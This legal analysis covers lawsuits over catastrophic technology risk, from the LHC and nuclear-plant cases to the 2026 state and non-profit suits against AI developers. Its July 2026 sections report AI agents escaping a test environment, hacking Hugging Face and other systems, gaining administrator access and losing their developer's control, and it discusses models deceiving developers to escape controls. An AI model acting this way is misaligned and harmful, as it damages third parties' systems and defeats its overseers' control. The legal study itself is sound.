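In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner told a federal district court in Hawaii that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might end human life. They said it might create a small black hole that swallowed the Earth, turn the planet into an exotic form of matter called a strangelet, or start a runaway reaction through particles called magnetic monopoles. CERN's safety review found no basis for concern about any new particles or forms of matter. The claimants argued that American agencies had helped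 build the collider without preparing the environmental study that federal law requires for "major Federal actions". The United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. Judge Helen Gillmor held that this involvement was too small for the statute to apply, so she did not have to decide whether the collider was safe.

Wagner appealed and lost in 2010. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reproduces the decision in full. The court gave three reasons: Wagner had alleged only "potential adverse consequences" and not a "credible threat of harm", the lack of an American study would not cause the Earth's destruction, and an order against the American government would not stop CERN, which was not a party. Only the first reason would carry over to a suit against a company that trains its own model, since that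 company controls the danger and an order could bind it.

The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) considered a complaint from a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, who wanted Germany to use its influence as a member state to limit the energy of CERN's collider. She relied on the constitutional right to life, which obliges the German state to protect people from dangers that others create. The court held that the graver the danger, the lower the probability at which the state must act. An event of "apocalyptic" scale must be practically excluded on current science and technology. If it remains a comprehensible possibility that scientists discuss or cannot fully rule out, the state must take precautions and refrain from any part it plays in the activity.

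The court still ruled against her, saying she had been "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as translated in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). Most physicists rejected the premises of the disaster theories, and even the minority argued only that nobody had yet refuted them. The judges held that isolated warnings do not oblige a government to disprove a danger by experiment, because officials would then be unable to tell serious warnings from baseless prophecies. They also held that courts should let the government weigh scientific opinion and check only that it did so responsibly. A later German ruling reached the same result, relying on CERN's safety reports, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

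A similar complaint about AI would start from a stronger position, because the heads of several AI companies have publicly said that catastrophe is possible, whereas CERN's scientists denied that their machine posed any danger. The claimant would still have to show that the state had done nothing, or that its measures were plainly unsuitable or wholly inadequate. Germany could reply that the European Union's AI Act already regulates the most capable models.

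### Nuclear plants and the right to a hearing

The European Court of Human Rights applied a stricter test in *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997). People living near the Mühleberg nuclear power station objected when the Swiss government extended its operating licence. No Swiss court could review that decision, so they complained that Switzerland had denied them a hearing. The European court rejected the complaint by twelve votes to eight. It held that the residents had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a danger that was "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent", so the connection between the licence and their right to physical safety was too remote to entitle them to a court hearing.

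The dissenters asked whether people must suffer radiation before they can go to court. They had a point, because the residents wanted an independent court to examine how dangerous the plant was, and the majority required them to prove the danger first. The court nevertheless reached the same result about a second Swiss plant in *Athanassoglou v. Switzerland* (2000), adding that each country should decide through its democratic process how to regulate nuclear power. It took a broader view of access to court for a climate association in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024).

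This test would be even harder to apply to an AI model than to a reactor. A reactor's neighbours can at least argue that an accident would reach them first. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, a person living beside the data centre may be in no more danger than someone on another continent.

### How far the precautionary principle helps

The dissenters in *Balmer-Schafroth* also invoked the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle has helped regulators defend their decisions more than it has helped private people challenge the decisions of others, even though it seems well suited to case B.

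In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the European Union's General Court upheld a ban on feeding certain antibiotics to farm animals. The Union had imposed the ban for fear of resistant bacteria, before scientists had established how serious the threat was. The judges allowed the Union to act on incomplete evidence, though not on a purely hypothetical risk. A regulator that halted the release of an AI model could cite this ruling to defend itself against the developer. The ruling would be less useful to a citizen whose regulator had done nothing, because it allows regulators to act early but doesn't require them to.

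An Australian judge went further in *Telstra v. Hornsby Shire Council* (2006), a dispute over a mobile phone mast. The judge held that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, and considerable scientific uncertainty about it, the burden of proof shifts to the developer, who must show that the threat is absent or negligible. But the burden shifts only after the threat has been established, and the residents' fears about radiation did not establish one because the mast's emissions were far below the official safety limit.

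In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights applied the precautionary principle in favour of a father and son who lived near a gold mine that had spilled cyanide in a major accident. They could not prove that the pollution had worsened the son's asthma, but the court still held Romania responsible for failing to assess the risks properly and inform the public. Because the accident had already happened, the danger was less in doubt than it would be with an untested AI model.

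American federal law contains no general precautionary principle. The claimants in *Sancho* cited European policy documents that endorse it, and Gillmor rejected that part of their case at the hearing because the United States had never adopted those documents.

### Orders to stop before anyone is hurt

A claimant who has standing must still persuade the court that the danger justifies an injunction. English judges call an injunction against threatened harm *quia timet* ("because he fears"), and have traditionally required proof that the danger is imminent and the likely damage very substantial.

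In *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), a paper maker asked a court to stop a chemical company from piling up waste beside the river that supplied his mill. Everyone expected the heap to give off a harmful liquid within a few years. The judge refused, partly because the company might keep the liquid out of the river and partly because someone might discover how to make it harmless first. AI developers could similarly argue that safety research might find a way to prevent a predicted harm. In 1904 another English judge refused to stop Nottingham's council from using a site as a smallpox hospital, because the neighbours had not proved that the disease would spread to them through the air.

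American courts can be more willing to act when lives are at stake. The closest precedent Johnson (2009) found in *The Black Hole Case* that might support an injunction against the collider was a dispute between a Kentucky railway company and a mine. The company wanted to stop the mine from removing the coal pillars that held up a mountainside above the railway's tracks. The trial judge thought a landslide was very unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeals court reversed his decision in 1946, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

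Taken literally, that sentence would justify stopping almost any new technology. But the facts were much narrower, since the trial judge had found that some slippage was probable, and the railway owned the land on which it would fall. Johnson himself accepts that courts rarely forbid conduct just because it is careless. Legislatures and regulators usually deal with such dangers, and until someone is hurt, no one can be sure that the defendant will violate anyone's rights.

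He also shows why judges cannot easily escape the problem by weighing costs and benefits. Under a common test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, a probability of zero gives an expected loss of zero, while a probability of one in a trillion gives an infinite one. Either probability could be a fair translation of a physicist's statement that the risk is insignificant.

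Finite numbers are little better. Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, had examined an older collider on Long Island. He assumed benefits of $2.1 billion, costs of $1.7 billion, and a 1 in 1 million chance over ten years of an extinction that would cost $500 trillion. The expected loss from extinction is $500 million, which gives the project a net loss of $100 million. Johnson changed the benefits to $3 billion and the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson seems to have left out Posner's doubling of the total to allow for future lives, which would reduce the gain to about $950 million. At the $5 million per life that economists often use, the expected loss grows to $30 billion, far more than the benefits.

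Some courts grant a temporary injunction if the claimant raises "serious questions" and would suffer far more without the order than the defendant would with it. Johnson observes that the end of the world easily meets the second condition, so the outcome depends on whether the questions are serious. The Supreme Court limited this approach in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, by requiring irreparable harm to be likely and not merely possible. The size of the disaster in case B would therefore not make up for a low probability.

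Expert evidence could be stronger in an AI case than in the collider cases. Johnson pointed out that the only decisive test of the black hole theory would have destroyed everything, including the court. Researchers can safely test parts of the danger from an AI model, for example by measuring how much it helps people with laboratory work or checking whether it gets out of a restricted computer system.

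### Developers' estimates and the incidents of 2026

The non-profits that sued five AI companies in San Francisco in November 2026 made the companies' own statements central to their case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* repeats Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes very badly. It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

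American rules of evidence generally let a claimant use a company's own statements against it. If the company has warned of a danger, it will also find it harder to dismiss that danger as fantasy. But companies have a legal reason to list every imaginable risk in investor filings, so a judge may give those warnings less weight.

Amodei's estimate of one in four is 50,000 times the cancer risk that the D.C. Circuit accepted in 2006, but it covers AI as a whole. Suppose that releasing one model raises the chance of disaster from 25% to 25.01%. The total risk is plainly substantial, as *Public Citizen* requires, but the test also requires a substantial increase in risk, and a court could easily find an increase of 1 in 10,000 too small. The developer could also answer with a favourable estimate for that model, as the American agencies answered Sancho and Wagner with CERN's safety review. A company's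 acceptance of the danger in general terms is not enough either. In *Hunt*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii observed that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries certain risks, but the complaint still failed.

The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence because they have already happened. Besides the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the non-profits prove these allegations, developers can no longer describe loss of control as merely theoretical. In *Clapper*'s terms, several steps in the chain of events leading to harm will already have occurred at least once.

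The incidents are weaker evidence of what will happen to a particular claimant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the police had choked a driver until he lost consciousness. The Supreme Court let him seek damages, but not an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. An organisation that AI agents had hacked once would face the same objection, though one that they attacked repeatedly might overcome it. The incidents are also much better evidence of further intrusions than of a future epidemic. A court might therefore order a developer to keep its agents out of other people's computers but find the evidence too weak to justify stopping it from training a new model.

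## State attorneys general

Every American state has an attorney general who can sue in the state's name. This avoids most of the standing problem, because the state sues for the whole public and does not have to show that anyone was harmed more than others. Hunt lost in federal court partly because the dangers he described faced every resident of Hawaii. If Hawaii's attorney general had sued over the same dangers in state court, the fact that they faced everyone would have been a reason to hear the case.

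Consumer protection statutes are written to let attorneys general sue on the public's behalf. California's unfair competition law lets private people sue only if they have lost money or property, but the attorney general can sue without such a loss. Florida's equivalent requires the state to determine that a suit serves the public interest, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI addresses this requirement in one sentence. State courts also do not have to apply the Article III standing test, which binds only federal courts.

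Attorneys general may also find injunctions easier to obtain. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California's Supreme Court held that when a public body sues under a law that provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The presumption does not hold if the defendant shows that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm. Private claimants do not get this presumption.

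### The July 2026 incident

Much of the recent litigation concerns an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and onto the internet. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. METR, an independent evaluator, put the number of attacking agents at about 700. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

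OpenAI had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained in a letter to the company, written on behalf of several states, that it had also failed to confirm that the test environment was isolated.

Attorneys general can investigate before they sue, but private claimants usually see a company's internal documents only if their case survives a motion to dismiss. Iowa's Brenna Bird led 15 states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). She wrote of "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States" (Fox Business, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Alabama then issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and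 Sam Altman*, 2026).

### Florida's suit

Florida sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the attack. Its complaint makes ten claims. Four are under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

Most of the alleged facts concern people who have used ChatGPT. Florida alleges that the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and made teenagers dependent on a product that imitates compassion. It also alleges that OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, and that tens of thousands of Florida children that age use ChatGPT.

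The complaint mentions catastrophic risk only briefly. In the claim for defective design, Florida argues that the dangers of ChatGPT outweigh its benefits, and includes human extinction among those dangers. It says OpenAI and Altman have acknowledged this danger. The next paragraph discusses harms happening "more immediately". Florida asked for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and orders against misleading the public and unlawfully collecting children's data. It did not ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing models.

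OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised a federal question because one claim relied on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. OpenAI could not use the rule on disputes between citizens of different states, because a state is not a citizen of any state. Florida replied that it cited the federal act only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under Florida law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The federal court sent the case back to state court in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

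Florida asked for much more on 28 September, in a motion for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. It would also restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Florida wrote, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," citing OpenAI's calls for regulation.

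Florida's motion relies on the Hugging Face attack, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. It also cites a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) adds that investigators know of no real-world harm from most of the incidents they have examined so far.

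OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and that the company wanted policies for the whole industry. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models, but the pause ended on 1 October. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists both the suit and the motion as undecided.

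The request about new models is harder to fit under Florida's consumer statute than the rest of the case. The statute covers "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, providing or offering goods and services. Selling ChatGPT to families in Florida plainly qualifies, but training an unreleased model in another state may not. A judge could therefore accept everything Florida alleges about children and still refuse to restrict training.

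### The eight-state suits

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it and keep talking, and then misled the public about its safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to hurt themselves or others. The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product.

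Xinhua reports that some of them also seek to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. There is no agreed way to demonstrate this, so such an order could amount to a ban.

OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for teenagers. As in Florida, it asked for industry-wide rules.

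The suits follow litigation over social media in which Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Filing separately helps the states because a defeat in Iowa would not bind a judge in Montana. It also creates a risk that OpenAI will face conflicting orders about a single product.

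### California's suit over testing

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco, where the company is based. His complaint differs from the others because it concerns how OpenAI develops and tests models, including models that no customer has used. It relies on the unfair competition law and the statute that lets public officials act against a public nuisance.

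Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. He also describes similar attacks that came to light after the one on Hugging Face, including one in which agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

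The deception claim rests on OpenAI's public assurances, which according to the complaint said that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. If Bonta proves that those assurances were false, he does not have to estimate the chance of a disaster. California's law also covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent "business act or practice", which fits testing better than Florida's wording does.

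In a case that is only weeks old, Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones and pay civil penalties. Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions.

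### Public nuisance step by step

Florida and California both plead public nuisance, which could reach dangers that no safety statute covers. The state must identify a public right and show that the defendant interfered with it substantially and unreasonably. Courts usually judge reasonableness by weighing the harm against the usefulness of the activity. The state must also connect the defendant to the interference, and courts disagree about whether the defendant must still control whatever is causing it. If the state proves all this, the court can order abatement, which requires the defendant to remove the nuisance or pay for its removal.

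Traditional public nuisance cases involve blocked roads and polluted rivers. Since the 1990s, states and cities have tried to extend the doctrine to products, with mixed results.

The opioid litigation brought in more than $50 billion, but mostly through settlements, in which no court has to decide whether the legal theory is sound. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out the state's $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson. It held that nuisance law does not cover making and selling lawful products, partly because the company had no control over its pills after selling them. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the state's product liability statute barred similar claims. But in 2022, a federal judge applying California law held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable to San Francisco for public nuisance.

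Most early suits against gun makers failed. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's suit in 2004, doubting that the public has a right to be free from the threat that other people will misuse a lawful product. Congress barred most such suits in 2005, with some exceptions. New York passed a statute in 2021 to use one of those exceptions, and a federal appeals court upheld the statute in 2025.

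Climate suits depend on whether federal law allows state-law claims. In 2021, a federal appeals court dismissed New York City's suit against oil companies, ruling that global emissions are a federal matter. The supreme courts of Hawaii and Colorado have let similar suits go ahead, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to review the Colorado decision.

California is a favourable place to bring a nuisance claim. In 2017 its Court of Appeal upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing that it poisoned children. The companies had stopped selling the paint decades earlier, but the court held that they had helped create the hazard and could be made to pay for removing it.

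The Hugging Face attack is in one respect a better nuisance case than any of these. A gun maker can blame the person who fired the gun, and a drug company can blame doctors and dealers. OpenAI's agents were running in its own research environment on tasks it had set, so the company has no customer to blame for the attack. Florida's nuisance claim is closer to the opioid cases, because it concerns what people did after using a product.

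The public right is harder for California to establish. Hacking one company is a wrong to that company, and OpenAI can argue that a thousand such wrongs would still be private. Bonta answers that the testing threatens any computer connected to the internet, and that governments, businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves. That argument would be stronger if agents had disrupted a hospital or a power grid.

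### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have also passed laws specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

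Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. SB 53 lets employees sue if a company punishes them for raising safety concerns, but it gives people endangered by a model no right to enforce the law.

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI rated as highly capable at hacking. OpenAI's framework seemed to require safeguards against misbehaviour by any model with that rating, and The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that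 could also work autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project could not ask a judge which reading was right and could only complain to the attorney general, whose office declined to say whether it was investigating.

The Hugging Face attack in July exposed other gaps in SB 53. The law treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the attack fell into this category.

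Even a clear breach of SB 53 would cost OpenAI little. Florida's complaint values the company at more than $850 billion, so a $1 million penalty is about 0.0001% of its value. SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own frameworks but sets no standard for containing a model during tests. These limits may explain why the title page of California's complaint cites two much older laws rather than SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can also rely on a breach of another statute.

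### What can stop an attorney general

Nobody can make an attorney general sue. Injured residents cannot appeal a refusal and have no say in a settlement. Most attorneys general are elected and must divide a limited budget among AI, fraud, opioids and much else. Florida's complaint lists lawyers from a private firm, Keller Postman, alongside the state's own.

Party politics affects which attorneys general join a case. All those in the eight-state group except Arizona's are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Bonta is a Democrat, so attorneys general from both parties are concerned about OpenAI, but they have not yet brought a large joint case.

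Subpoenas help only if the company answers them fully. Bonta complains that OpenAI supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A court can order the company to hand over more, but that takes time. A reporting law that covered every loss of control would have given the state much of this information without a subpoena.

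The federal government could remove some of these powers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general consumer and child protection laws. In late September, Walker and Lotz still described the federal government as declining to enact guardrails of its own.

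The claims about children and misleading advertising would probably survive a law like the one proposed. Florida's request to restrict new models and much of California's case over testing would be at risk because both regulate development, even though they rest on general laws. The gun litigation is a precedent, as Congress also intervened there while suits were under way.

OpenAI has lost, for now, its argument that federal law governs the subject of Florida's case so fully that it turns the state claims into federal ones. The judge held that this doctrine, called "complete preemption," did not apply and returned the case to state court. The ruling decided only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue there that federal law defeats particular claims.

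### The test cases for a state

Case A, the scoring system that overcharges five million people, is well suited to an attorney general. High prices are not unlawful in themselves, so the state would have to show that the company misled customers or treated them unfairly. Under a common test, which Florida's complaint sets out, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, and customers cannot avoid an overcharge they do not know about.

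Penalties also make the case worth bringing. Suppose 600,000 of the customers live in California and together lose $12 million a year. The state's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, or $1.5 billion if a court counts one violation per customer. Judges often set a much lower figure. Customers in other states would depend on their own attorneys general.

In case B, where a model carries a small chance of causing mass harm, an attorney general can go to court before anyone has been hurt, as California and Florida have done. How far the case gets depends on the developer's record. If the company has already lost control of its agents or made false statements about its safety measures, the state can try to prove those facts now. It has much less to prove against a careful company that openly announces a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. That company has deceived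 no one, it complies with SB 53 if it follows its framework, and a nuisance claim against it would depend entirely on a forecast. The most likely order would require better containment and monitoring, which a judge can define more easily than "independent guardrails".

In case C, the state has an advantage over any living claimant because it will still exist when the people who could be harmed are born. But the legislature has to pass a law that the attorney general can enforce on their behalf, and consumer statutes protect today's customers. A nuisance claim might work if the decision to hand an essential service over to AI systems already endangered the public in some way. If the state government itself made that decision, the attorney general would normally defend it.

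## Non-profits and individuals in United States state courts

If an attorney general declines to sue, private claimants can still go to state court. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that the federal standing test does not bind state judges, even when they decide questions of federal law. Each state sets its own rule, and Texas follows the federal test closely. North Carolina's Supreme Court held in 2021 that the state constitution does not require an injury in fact. It let a candidate's committee sue over a political advertisement that lacked legally required disclosures, even though the candidate had won the election.

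State legislatures can therefore let people sue over a breach that has not hurt them, which Congress cannot do. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a mother sue an amusement park for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint, without requiring her to prove any further harm. Since 1970, Michigan has let "any person" sue to protect its air and water. A state could likewise let any resident enforce an AI safety law, but California and New York gave that power only to their attorneys general.

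### Moving a case to federal court

A defendant can often move a case from state to federal court (removal), usually because it raises a federal question or is between citizens of different states. If the claimant lacks Article III standing, the federal court has no power to hear the case and normally must send it back to state court (remand) instead of dismissing it.

This rule can reverse the usual arguments about injury. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), Illinois residents sued a company that had built a facial recognition database from internet photographs. They filed in state court and alleged only that Clearview had broken the Illinois law, with no other injury. Clearview moved the case to federal court and, to keep it there, had to argue that the residents had been injured, while the residents argued that they had not. A federal appeals court agreed with the residents and let the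 case return to state court.

Hunt sued OpenAI in federal court over the dangers of AI, and the judge dismissed the case because Hunt lacked standing. If Hunt had sued in a Hawaii state court and OpenAI had removed the case to federal court, a judge who found that he lacked standing would normally have sent it back to state court instead of dismissing it.

### *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*

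The largest private suit over AI risk is in a state court. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued in San Francisco Superior Court: the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI, and Public Citizen, the consumer group that had lost the federal tyre-pressure case. The defendants are seven legal entities belonging to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for the non-profits.

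The non-profits call five practices unlawful under California's unfair competition law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Two concern development: letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, and building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence. The other three concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. Hacking is already illegal, but no statute forbids building a very capable AI system, so the two claims about development need more legal support.

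The non-profits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its most capable system on the filing date. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

Besides Dario Amodei's estimate, the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Mark Zuckerberg's concern about keeping superintelligence under human control. The incidents it lists vary in seriousness. One, in which an AI agent got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data, was far from catastrophic.

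Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but doubts that it justifies the order. He objects that the non-profits equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. Engineers cannot predict everything about aircraft or medicines either, but regulators allow them once the risks are managed well enough. The comparison helps the developers less than it seems to, because aircraft makers and drug companies need official approval before they sell anything.

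OpenAI and Anthropic could cite an accord they signed at the White House in September, which calls for companies to commission outside safety checks. The accord has no mandatory timetable or penalty, according to EconoTimes. Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately reply, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court response from the companies and no ruling. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the papers.

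It would be difficult for the companies to remove the case to federal court. A company generally cannot remove a case on the ground that the parties are from different states if any defendant is a citizen of the state where the claimant sued, and most of these companies have their headquarters in California. They would have to show that the case raises a federal question. Even then, a federal judge who decided that the non-profits lacked Article III standing would probably send the case back to state court in San Francisco.

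### What the non-profits must have lost

Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's unfair competition law on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers abused this by demanding settlements from thousands of garages, restaurants and other small businesses over trivial breaches. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private claimant to have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. State courts don't have to apply the federal injury requirement, but this statute includes it and also requires a financial loss.

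The loss can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), California's Supreme Court let shoppers sue over locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts, because they said they would not have bought the locks otherwise. But an association must have suffered a loss of its own, whereas in federal court it could rely on money its members lost.

*California Medical Association v. Aetna Health* (2023) made that easier. The health insurer Aetna had discouraged patients from seeing doctors outside its network by dropping, or threatening to drop, doctors who referred them there. The association represented more than 37,000 doctors, and its staff had spent time advising them and opposing the policy. Two lower courts held that it had lost no money or property. The state's Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the association would otherwise have used its staff to help members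 in other ways. As Jenner & Block's *California Supreme Court Opens Door for Nonprofits to Sue for Anticompetitive Practices* (2023) explains, the court did not count money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it. The practice must also have threatened a genuine mission that the organisation had before the dispute.

The AI complaint follows this ruling closely. ABC News reports that the non-profits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with harms threatened by "each of the companies'" models. The word "each" matters because a claimant has to connect its loss to every company it wants to restrain. A group that already worked on several subjects can prove it diverted resources more easily than one that campaigns only about AI, which may have spent its money as planned.

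The companies have a good counterargument, since Proposition 64 adopted the federal idea of injury in fact and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar theory in the mifepristone case a year after *Aetna*. The non-profits can answer that California's Supreme Court has final authority to interpret California statutes, and that a trial judge in San Francisco must follow *Aetna* until that court changes it.

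If the non-profits are right, they can establish standing without showing that a catastrophe is likely, because their loss is money they have already spent. The federal courts, by contrast, dismissed spending on precautions as self-inflicted in *Clapper*. The probability of catastrophe would still matter later, when the judge decided whether the companies' conduct was unlawful and what remedy to order.

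### Public nuisance without a public official

The unfair competition law lets a claimant "borrow" another law by treating a breach of it as an unlawful business practice. The non-profits borrow public nuisance law, alleging that the companies endanger health and interfere with the use of property such as computers. This poses a problem for them that California's attorney general does not face in his own nuisance claim against OpenAI.

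A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only by showing special injury, which traditionally means harm different in kind from what the rest of the public suffers. If a fallen tree blocks a road, a driver who is delayed like everyone else cannot sue, but a cyclist who hits the tree and breaks a leg can. The rule protects defendants from many suits over the same obstruction and leaves public officials to sue on the public's behalf.

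Everyone faces the risk of an epidemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, so anyone suing over it has the delayed driver's problem on a huge scale. A hacked organisation is closer to the cyclist, because it has paid to investigate and repair its own systems. It would have a better nuisance claim than any of the four non-profits, but less reason to ask for a freeze on the whole industry.

The non-profits may avoid the special injury rule by suing under California's unfair competition law. In 2013 the state's Supreme Court let bank customers use that law to enforce a federal disclosure statute, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under the statute. By analogy, the non-profits would need to show only the financial loss that Proposition 64 requires. The companies can reply that the special injury rule is a deliberate limit on private suits over public nuisance, and that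 a claimant should not escape it by bringing the same claim under another law.

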